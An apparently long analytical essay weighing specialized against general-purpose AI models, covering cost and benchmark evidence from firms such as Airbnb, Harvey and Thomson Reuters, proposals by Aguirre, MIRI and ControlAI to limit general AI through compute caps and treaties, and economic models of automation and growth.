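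Specialized hardware could widen the cost gap. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) calculate that the arithmetic behind one token from a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes 0.89 millijoules. In their measurements, an Nvidia B300 chip used 391 to 1,120 times as much, mainly because it moves data to and from external memory and runs layers of software that let it handle any model. They have designed a chip that is built for a single model architecture but can load new parameters for each new job. In their simulations, it serves twelve users with 1/690 of the energy the B300 uses and produces each user's tokens 110 times faster.

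The chip's designers work at Exstill, the company developing it, and nobody has manufactured it yet. The specialized models they trained for it beat other open models of similar size on tests of agents and financial reasoning, but those results are little evidence of how they compare with frontier models. The designers also intend the chip to run alongside a frontier model and handle the small jobs around it, such as safety checks, so their plan depends on a general-purpose model.

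### Tests on short, frequent jobs

Airbnb provides one of the clearest tests. In *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, Gibson and Elmalaha describe a classifier that checks content for violations of the company's transparent-pricing rules before it appears on the site. It handles thousands of items a minute and must answer within 200 milliseconds. The engineers fine-tuned a small version of Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 on hundreds of thousands of examples and compared it with other models on 10,000 examples held out from training.

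The engineers scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of flagged items that really break the rules) with recall (the share of violations the model catches). Fine-tuning raised the small model's F1 from 0.563 to 0.902. The general-purpose GPT-6.1 Sol had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.96, for an F1 of about 0.88. When they replaced their 400-word prompt with a 2,700-word one full of worked examples, proprietary chat models gained one to three points and roughly matched the fine-tuned model.

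The models were therefore close to tied on quality, but the small model was much faster. It typically answered in 35 milliseconds, while GPT-6.1 Sol took about 900. It also cost around 1% as much to run at Airbnb's volume. The frontier models were cheaper only below about 15 to 30 requests a minute, when a dedicated chip would sit idle most of the time. These running costs exclude the engineers' time and the work of labelling the examples. Gibson and Elmalaha recommend a frontier model for jobs that are rare or change from week to week. They were testing their own company's fine-tuning framework, but Airbnb buys AI and has little to gain from overstating how well small models perform.

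A specialized model can also do a job better if it learns something general models have had no chance to learn. The investment firm Bridgewater wanted a model to sort its investors' reading. Its staff find these judgements easy but can't fully explain them. For example, they treat an article about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland as irrelevant and one about his threat of new tariffs on China as relevant. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, tested frontier models on six tasks of this sort. The models averaged about 50% accuracy with simple prompts and reached between 74% and 78% with prompts written by experts, but the investors wanted at least 80%.

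The team then trained a model on the investors' own labels and found that it beat every frontier model they had tested, at a fraction of the cost. "Accuracy" here means agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so the test doesn't measure whether their judgments make money. Thinking Machines, which took part in the work, sells the fine-tuning service the team used. General-purpose models held the top three places on the longer research tasks in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* in November 2026, led by Claude Fable 5.2 at 69.5%.

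Other reports of savings are weaker evidence for specialization than they look. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely quotes Pinterest's chief executive telling investors on an earnings call that open models cost the company less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. The executive also said the open models perform better because Pinterest trains them further on its own data. He had an incentive to present the company as efficient, and the 8% combines the lower price of open-weight models with any gain from that training. He gave no test scores that would separate the two.

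Uber's savings come mostly from cheaper general-purpose models. According to Gergely, Uber cut the cost of an AI session by 52% through open-weight models, less reasoning effort and better reuse of earlier prompts. Its most expensive open-weight option costs $0.30 per code review, compared with $0.50 to $2.50 for frontier models.

*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) also reports savings without a specialized model, on a banking benchmark. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one set-up, sent difficult cases to a larger model. His cost figures exclude the developers' time, and the method works only where someone can tell successful runs from failed ones.

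### Tests on long legal tasks

Specialized models have a less secure advantage on long tasks such as legal memos, which can take an agent hundreds of steps. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has twice tried to build a specialized model. Its *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) tested models on tasks drawn from lawyers' billing records, such as drafting a board resolution or finding contradictions in trial documents. Harvey's models produced 74% of what an expert lawyer's answer would contain. General models at the time scored about 60%, according to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026).

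Harvey's lead lasted less than nine months. By May 2025, Harvey had found that seven models running inside its software outperformed its original system, and Google (2025) reported a score of 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By February 2026, the best general models had reached 90%. Their legal reasoning improved as they improved overall, and Harvey had to compete on its software and its knowledge of law firms.

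In 2026 Harvey tried again with a model called Tenet. Harvey started from Kimi K3, a general-purpose open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and trained it further on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. For each task, the model received a short request of the kind a partner might write, a folder of client documents and the tools to search them. Another AI model marked the results against about 50 criteria per task, and the training rewarded better and shorter work.

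On Harvey's newer and harder Legal Agent Benchmark, a task passes only if the work meets every criterion. Fireworks AI reports that Tenet passed 19.7% of tasks it had not seen in training, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. Tenet cost $5.92 per task, slightly more than Kimi K3's $5.62. The pass rate is very sensitive to small improvements. If every task had 50 criteria and the models met or missed each one independently, these results would mean that Kimi K3 met 95.6% of criteria and Tenet met 96.8%. A gain of about one percentage point in criteria met would therefore nearly double the number of tasks passed. That could be valuable to a law firm, because someone has to find and fix the model's mistakes.

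Harvey wrote this benchmark and trained Tenet on tasks with the same structure, so outside tests are more convincing. On the data company Mercor's test of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0%, against a published 58.8% for Kimi K3. But Harvey found that Kimi K3 reached 67.5% when it ran in Harvey's software, so 8.7 of the 15.2 points came from the software and at most 6.5 from the training. Tenet also came first on a second Harvey benchmark, for contracts, where Harvey ran all the tests itself. It beat Kimi K3 there by two percentage points, equivalent to one task out of 50.

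Both companies stood to gain from a good result, because Fireworks AI sells the training platform and Harvey pays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whenever it uses their models. The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here* points out that OpenAI has also invested in Harvey, so Harvey has used a Chinese model to reduce its dependence on one of its investors.

Tenet came second on the main benchmark when Harvey announced it, and newer general models have probably moved further ahead. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a revised version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon led on 19 November with 27.1%, followed by Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open at 25%. Tenet isn't listed, and scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Kimi K3 scored 12.9% on the revised version, about two points more than on the original. If Tenet's score rose by the same amount or in the same proportion,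 it would be between 22% and 24%. The test has only 120 tasks, so the gap between that and the leader's score could be due to chance. But Muse Ember cost just $0.12 a task, so Tenet may no longer have a price advantage.

Prices for this kind of work change very quickly. Before Tenet, Fireworks AI had fine-tuned an earlier Kimi model that completed 15 out of 100 Harvey tasks for $84, while the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.7 completed 14 for $954. The one-task difference is no evidence of better quality, but the specialist was about eleven times cheaper. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the best general model on its version of the test cost about $18.90 a task. By November, at least one general model could also do such work cheaply.

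Harvey's results look better on more narrowly defined jobs. For a product that extracts the same facts from up to 10,000 documents, Harvey trained a version of GLM-5.2, another open-weight general model. The trained version beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost. A smaller model that had learned from a simulated law firm's past cases found relevant ones about as well as frontier models did, and cut the cost of each query by 90%. These are again Harvey's own tests, but they fit the results from Airbnb and Bridgewater, where the job was repetitive and the specialized model could learn from material the general models lacked.

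*Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, reports that Thomson Reuters trained Qwen3.5-397B further with an emphasis on law, tax and journalism. The model's average legal score rose from 73.3 to 78.4, just above the frontier model Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3. On tax it scored 85.1, behind Opus at 86.3. Experts preferred its legal answers to those of five general models in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the model. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project, including staff and reusable research, cost about $40 million. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, ran the evaluation itself.

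The resulting model is still general-purpose, and Chen and colleagues describe it that way. It became better at following instructions and handling long documents but somewhat worse at coding, where its score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Tenet also kept its knowledge of law outside the tasks it trained on. Because neither model is small and each can still do many jobs, they are good evidence for extra training in a particular field but can't show what a system without general abilities would achieve.

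### How long a lead lasts

Harvey's first models followed the same pattern as BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model that the financial company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. Bloomberg had trained it from scratch on a mixture of financial and general text, and it beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. But OpenAI had released the general-purpose GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 was better at judging the sentiment of financial news and answering questions about company accounts.

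In 2023, a specialized model led on medical exam questions for about six months. Google adapted its general model PaLM 2 to medicine, and in May the resulting model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. In November, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that better prompts had raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without any medical training. Microsoft was the largest investor in OpenAI, which made GPT-4, so both Microsoft and Google had a reason to favor their own approach.

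Specialized mathematics systems stayed ahead of general-purpose models for about a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes proofs in the formal language Lean, and its geometry program AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took days. A year later, general-purpose reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard within the contest's time limit, working in ordinary language. Google's model was still a little specialized, because it had received some extra training on mathematical solutions.

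General models have since gone far beyond school contests. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the proof was written in Lean, so a computer could check it step by step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's proof checker is a narrow program that does one job with near-perfect reliability, so narrow software was still important, but as a tool for checking a general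 model's work.

Some specialized models compete on speed. Cursor and Cognition, which sell programming tools, each released a coding model in October 2025. Cursor's Composer scored below GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the company's own benchmark, but it was about four times as fast as models of similar ability. Cognition's SWE-1.5, which was trained from an open-weight model, came close to Sonnet 4.5 on a public test, and the company reported that it ran up to 13 times as fast. A better general model doesn't immediately remove this advantage, because programmers may prefer getting a good answer quickly to waiting for a better one.

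A specialized model's lead in quality probably lasts longest when the knowledge it needs isn't public. Textbooks and court records contain plenty of legal reasoning, and general models' scores on Harvey's first benchmark rose from 60% to 90% in about a year and a half. But a particular investor's taste isn't written down anywhere, and successive versions of Claude Opus improved only from 77.2% to 78.0% on Bridgewater's tasks between February and May 2026 with the best prompts, according to Su and colleagues. Three months is a short period, but a developer of general models would find it hard to close this gap without the investors' labels.

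A company can also renew its lead by adapting a newer model. Chen and colleagues estimate that their training was worth up to seven months of progress at the leading AI companies, and it took them three months from their first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B. If both figures hold for the next model, Thomson Reuters could stay competitive by repeating the process, but only if someone keeps releasing better general models. Almost all the successful specialized models discussed here, from Airbnb's small classifier to Tenet, were adapted from general models. BloombergGPT was not, and it was already behind when it was released.

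## The proposal to build powerful tools and forgo general AI

Companies like Airbnb choose specialized models to save money or get better results, and they can go back to a general model whenever they like. Aguirre wants governments to restrict that choice for safety reasons. The non-profits Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and ControlAI have written plans to stop superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

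### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre reads the letters of AGI as autonomy, generality and intelligence, and describes what it takes to be strong in each:

- A system has strong autonomy if it can do long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. Driverless cars and trading bots qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some its developers never trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold and driverless cars don't.
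- It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 qualify, but GPT-4 doesn't.

According to Aguirre, only humans currently combine autonomy, generality and intelligence at a high level, and an AI that did so could replace humans wholesale. Tool AI lacks at least one of the three and stays under human control. He compares tool AI to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but isn't inherently unsafe, and full AGI to a pet tiger.

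Under Aguirre's standard for control, people should make the important decisions, and any part of a system that acts alone should come with a numerical estimate of how likely it is to fail and a reason to believe that estimate. He hopes developers will eventually prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut a system down, but so far they can prove only simple properties of quite short programs.

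He proposes five tiers of regulation. The examples below follow from his own ratings.

| Tier | Strong in | Example | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of the three | Siri | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | AlphaFold, GPT-4 | Nothing | Possibly a safety case (a reasoned argument that the system is safe) |
| 2 | Two | o3, MuZero | Registration | A safety case and independent audits |
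| 3 | All three | None in March 2025 | Official approval of a safety plan | A guaranteed limit on risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any model above the computing limits | None in March 2025 | Banned | Banned |

Aguirre places MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play board games and simple video games, in the same tier as o3 because he rates it as strong in generality. That seems far too strict for a program that plays games. He also concedes that the properties are hard to separate. Increasing one greatly tends to increase the others, and it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

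### Computing limits and liability

The limits in the top tier are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a system. No model had reached the training limit by March 2025. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to keep up with human thought, about 30,000 times less than the running limit. But he estimates that o3 needed around 10²⁰, the limit itself, to solve a set of abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person.

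A model's total includes the computation used to train any other model that helped to train it. If a company distils a tiny ticket-sorting model from a teacher trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the tiny model's total is also at least 5 × 10²⁶. This rule makes it harder to get around the limit by copying a general model into a small one, but it also hinders the industry Aguirre hopes to encourage. He expects companies under his limits to put more effort into smaller, more specialized models, and notes that developers already distil many of those from larger ones.

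Developers of AI that is strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and everyone who helped build it would share the liability. Executives could face personal liability for gross negligence, and prison in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or provably safe, or that it used at most a tenth of the permitted computation. The ticket-sorter would use more computation than that, but its developer could easily show that it was narrow. Aguirre expects the threat of liability to work faster than regulation, because the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law.

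### How much Aguirre thinks society would lose

Aguirre claims that tool AI can deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants" and that "we may lose surprisingly little". He supports this mostly with examples and informed opinion, and doesn't estimate how much output or revenue would depend on full AGI.

He quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thinks that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" if developers kept refining them but built nothing bigger. Webb may be right, but GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, so his remark supports stopping at some level of capability but not the idea that narrow systems would be enough.

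AlphaFold is better evidence for narrow AI. Aguirre notes that training it took a hundred-thousandth of the computation GPT-4 needed, so at least one very useful system falls well below any of the proposed limits. But he admits that driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires a lot of knowledge about the world before a car is reliable enough to be safe. He suggests that developers compromise by spending half their computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of skills. That would produce something like Thomson Reuters's legal model, which is still general-purpose.

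He also argues that science already has plenty of experts, who would gain enormously from better tools. Nuclear physicists, for example, don't need an AI nuclear physicist because they already have that expertise. He accepts that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost". But if general AI turns out to offer benefits that tools can't, he thinks society can build it later, once it is safe, and almost everyone will still benefit. This is a reasonable argument for caution, though "almost everyone" leaves out people who would die of a curable disease during the wait.

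Aguirre's proposal would keep some of the economic value of automation, because tools would still automate a lot of work. *Engineering the future*, Keep The Future Human's web version of his chapter on tools, predicts that if governments prevented AGI, far fewer jobs would go entirely to AI agents, but huge numbers of workers would probably still lose their jobs over a period of years.

Other writers expect much of the progress people hope for to come without AGI. An online essay, *Concrete positive visions for a future without AGI*, treats abundant energy as a matter of "when" and "how", if regulation doesn't get in the way. It also expresses the hope that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, will improve decisions about law and government. Neither example depends much on AI of any kind, so the essay mostly argues that the future could be good without AGI. Sceptics reply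 that progress in fields such as spaceflight and genetic screening is slow, and that new ideas will become scarcer as populations shrink.

### Treaties that exempt narrow AI

The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much stricter than Aguirre's plan. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. People could keep using existing models but train them further only up to 10²³ operations.

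The treaty's technical body could let developers of driverless cars or medical technology exceed the main limit under supervision, although the United States and China could each veto this. The treaty also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would remain legal, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026).

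Most of the specialized models that companies use today would probably survive. If Airbnb's small model has five billion parameters and learned from 300,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, training it would take about 10¹⁹ operations, at roughly six per parameter for every token. That is a thousandth of the level that requires approval. Companies could no longer update their specialized models by adapting better general ones, because almost nobody would be making those. But a specialized model's lead would also last longer, since no new frontier model would overtake it.

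Scher and colleagues are less optimistic than Aguirre about the benefits that would remain. They accept that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think these losses are justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable.

ControlAI has favoured limits on computation since at least *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which called for a global cap on training and for developers to demonstrate safety before proceeding. Its later plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. National rules would come first, then international institutions to maintain them, and finally research into powerful AI that people can control. Aguirre describes the plan as funnelling all frontier development through one international body. He endorses it but thinks it would take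 even more political will than his own plan.

The plan mainly targets superintelligence, which ControlAI's director, Andrea Miotti, describes in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* as AI that is "smarter than humans across a general range of tasks". This definition excludes narrow AI, so a superhuman chess engine would be allowed. It also excludes a system that is superhuman only at hacking, but ControlAI wants separate rules for dangerous abilities.

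### Testing the rules on a coding agent

A regulator could decide which systems to allow based on how much computation was used to train them, what they can do in tests, or what people use them for. Strong coding agents are a hard case for all three rules. Suppose a software company has an agent, built on a general-purpose model, that can write a program from a description, test it and fix the mistakes without help.

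Computation is easy to measure, but it is a poor indicator of a model's breadth. MIRI's limit and Aguirre's are both above the European Commission's threshold for general-purpose models, so a developer could train a general-purpose chatbot under either. But a weather model that needed 2 × 10²⁴ operations would break MIRI's limit unless it got an exemption. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate capabilities, but they chose computation because nobody can confidently predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

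Under MIRI's treaty, the software company could keep its agent if the underlying model already existed. The model's developer could also improve it a little. For a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, 10²³ operations would be enough for about a trillion tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Training a much better successor from scratch would be illegal without an exemption. The agent probably wouldn't get one, because the treaty is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research.

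The limits would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. They want to restrict research largely to prevent such gains. Aguirre would lower his limit as methods improved, and accepts that computation might eventually become a poor guide to capability.

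Tests of ability seem less likely to restrict harmless systems. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post, treats each possible ability as a dimension of a space and calls an AI "bounded" if it stays out of the region where combinations of abilities become catastrophic. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would prohibit some abilities, including hacking and automated AI research, and require companies to show that an AI won't use them before running it. Such tests are hard to apply to a strong coding agent. An agent that finds security holes in order to fix them can also help someone exploit them, and one that can write any program can write programs that train AI. Its developer could test it thoroughly and still miss an ability that a cleverer user would find.

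Aguirre's tiers also depend mainly on ability, and the coding agent's place in them is uncertain. He lists "advanced coding assistants" as tool AI. But the agent works alone on long tasks, runs on a general-purpose model and may well match experts in many fields, which would make it strong in all three properties. Having a programmer approve every step would not make it passive by Aguirre's definition, because a passive system must remain very limited in its actions even after modest changes, and removing the approval step is a very modest change. His assistants probably qualify as tools only if the underlying model is weaker than today's best.

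Rules about use would suit the software company best. They would let it use the agent to write insurance software but not to do AI research. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains supporters' argument that such rules leave developers free to experiment, though the paper favours regulating large AI developers as organisations. The weakness of rules about use is that the forbidden use needs no new model. An employee could ask the same agent for insurance software and then for a better training method, so enforcement would depend on someone noticing. If the company ran an open-weight model on its own computers, probably nobody outside the company would notice.

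I would expect a workable law to combine these rules, as MIRI's draft does.

### The competition objection

The economic objection to these proposals is that anyone who followed them would lose to competitors who didn't, and general AI would arrive anyway. A company that sells only tools may lose customers to one that sells general AI. A country that gives up general AI may fall behind in wealth and military power, and its companies might move abroad.

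Supporters largely agree, and reply that the limits must apply to everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. Aguirre likewise wants governments to stop companies and to be bound themselves by international agreements. He proposes that the United States first pause the largest training runs and warn other countries that it might resume them if they don't follow.

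Such a ban might be enforceable because AI hardware is hard to make. One company, ASML, builds the machines that etch advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. MIRI's treaty would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Someone cheating with the largest unmonitored cluster could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10²⁴. Countries that built superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes.

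This answers the objection only if the major powers sign, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. Until it does, a company that holds back alone gains nothing commercially.

The reply is also slightly at odds with Aguirre's optimism about tools. If tools could provide almost everything people want, a country that built only tools should have little to fear from one that built AGI. He explains that companies and governments are racing for other things. Companies hope to stop paying for human labour, and governments fear a decisive military disadvantage. He thinks both are mistaken because AGI would take power away from whoever built it, but this can deter them only if they believe it.

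## The case that most of the value depends on generality

The economic case for generality starts from the hope of no longer paying for human labour, which the companies Aguirre criticises share. Its proponents argue that labour is by far the largest thing AI could replace, and that any tasks left to people will hold back the rest. They also argue that one general model can do jobs too rare to justify a model of their own, and that a system that waits for human approval will lose to one that acts without it. Writers often present these arguments as reasons to build general-purpose models, but some of the arguments require only that AI cover most kinds of work, which a large enough set of narrow systems might also do.

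### Labour as the largest target

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, the critic of Drexler's report, expect most of AI's value to come from automating ordinary work. They wrote *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The essay disagrees with leaders of AI companies, who often predict that AI will do the most good by speeding up research. Hassabis, for example, hopes it will cure all diseases. If research did produce most of the value, that would be encouraging for narrow AI, because AlphaFold already does valuable scientific work.

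An input's output elasticity is the percentage by which output grows when that input grows by 1%. For labour in the United States it is around 0.6, so 1% more labour adds about 0.6% to output. Erdil and Barnett reckon that this is about five times the elasticity for research and development. The country also spends roughly 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

Past growth also suggests that research contributes less to output than labour does. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to private research, and Erdil and Barnett add the same amount for public research, bringing the total to about 20% of the growth. Around half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the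 spread of known methods. These estimates are rough, but even if research explained all the growth that extra equipment doesn't, as an influential 2020 paper assumed, the elasticity of output to research would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate researchers first. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O\*NET, an occupational survey that scores each task's importance, and guessed whether an AI could do each one using only abstract reasoning (language, logic, mathematics or code).

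| Importance | Task of a medical scientist | Abstract reasoning enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | Handle toxic materials safely | No |
| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, pesticides and microbes | No |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse tissue and cell samples | No |
| 82 | Standardise doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes |
| 78 | Develop medical methods and instruments | No |
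| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes |
| 77 | Study health and physiological processes | No |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes |
| 73 | Investigate how diseases arise and spread | No |
| 70 | Use laboratory equipment | No |
| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry | Yes |
| 60 | Advise doctors and other researchers | Yes |

Only six tasks passed, including just one of the five most important. The others need hands, special equipment or the ability to run a long project. The essay argues that by the time AI can do all of that, it will also be able to do most ordinary jobs, so it will probably automate a large share of those first. The argument is weaker for fields like mathematics, which need no laboratory. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis shows that AI can reach the top of such a field while people still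 do most ordinary jobs.

Critics of the essay think AI companies will automate their own research early, because their researchers are expensive, the work is lightly regulated, and the companies know it better than any other. Research also tolerates mistakes, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable. If AI research then sped up all other automation, its small share of past growth would understate its importance. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, so faster thinking would soon run into a shortage of computing power. They admit nobody has a good estimate of how soon.

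Another criticism is that the essay counts only economic output. A cure for cancer would be worth far more to patients than it would add to GDP. The criticism seems right, and it matters for narrow AI because scientific tools look much more valuable when the measure includes benefits nobody pays for.

If Erdil and Barnett are right about output, tools for scientists can't supply most of AI's economic value. But their argument is about which work AI should do, and it doesn't show that one model has to do all of it. Separate systems for driving, bookkeeping and warehouse work would also count as broad automation.

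### Unautomated tasks hold back the rest

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather made one kind of seal, called an O-ring, malfunction. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) used the accident to introduce a model in which a mistake in any one task can ruin the product. Each task preserves some fraction of the product's value, and the fractions multiply. If a product takes ten tasks and each preserves 95%, the product keeps 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its full value. If one task preserves only half the value, the product keeps at most half its full value, even if AI does the other nine perfectly.

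In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. When machines made farming far more productive, food became cheap and agriculture's share of the economy shrank, so further improvements in farming mattered less to growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", which in their model is the work that people still do.

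A standard formula shows how much this could limit AI:

Y = (s·A^ρ + 1 − s)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output as a multiple of today's, and s is the share of today's output that comes from the tasks AI takes over. A is the amount of those tasks done, also as a multiple of today's. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. The amount of human work on the remaining tasks stays fixed.

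Suppose AI takes over tasks worth 60% of output, so s = 0.6, and does ten times as much of them. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.06 + 0.4), about 2.2 times today's. If A grows without limit, the first term disappears and output approaches 1/0.4, or 2.5 times today's, which is only a little more than the tenfold increase achieves. If σ is 0.7, the cap is about 8.5 times today's output. At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = A^s, and output has no cap at this or any higher value of σ.

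The cap rises as AI takes over more of the economy:

| Share of output AI takes over | Cap if σ = 0.3 | Cap if σ = 0.5 | Cap if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 43 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 215 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 1,086 |

At σ = 0.5, raising coverage from 60% to 80% of tasks doubles the cap on output. Going from 90% to 95% also doubles it, though that adds only a quarter as much coverage. The last tasks covered are therefore worth the most, which is probably the best economic argument for breadth. If σ were 1 or higher, an AI that did one kind of task without limit could raise output without limit, and breadth would matter much less.

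In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use σ = 0.3, where σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. Most of the estimates they cite for how easily capital replaces labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ for tasks should be lower still. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, while the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as expected if σ is low. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed near 2% a year over that period.

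If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, doing a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity would raise GDP by less than a fifth. Even if σ is 0.5, doing all the work of today's software with infinite productivity would raise GDP by about 2%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up only after AI takes over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

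Some people think this is too pessimistic. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas companies have a strong incentive to aim it at bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI as a new kind of worker whose numbers can grow quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), predicts at least 30% because he expects automation to come earlier. Nobody has data on an economy with AI workers, so past values of σ may not apply to one.

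#### Could people and narrow tools fill the gaps?

The formula holds the amount of human work fixed, which is a harsh assumption. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, compares an economy where displaced workers can move freely to the remaining tasks with one where they can't move at all. In the 60% example, suppose labour is the only input and all the displaced workers move. Two and a half times as many people then do the remaining tasks, and if the new workers are as good at them as the existing ones, the cap at σ = 0.5 rises from 2.5 to 6.25. Retraining would take time, and some people would never be as good at their new work, so the real cap is probably between 2.5 and 6.25.

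People may also do the remaining work better. Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* studies workers who divide a fixed amount of time among essential tasks, so when a machine takes over one task, they can give more attention to the others. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can spend longer on strategy. A tool that does most of a job can therefore be worth more than the time it saves, which supports Aguirre's optimism about tools. But this benefit is also limited, because the worker's total time is fixed.

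Narrow tools could also cover the gaps together, as they have in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If that share had stayed at its 1950 level while machines and people improved as they did, the country would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. General-purpose AI contributed almost nothing to this, since it arrived at the end of the period. Machines such as combine harvesters and welding robots took over the work, along with software built for specific tasks.

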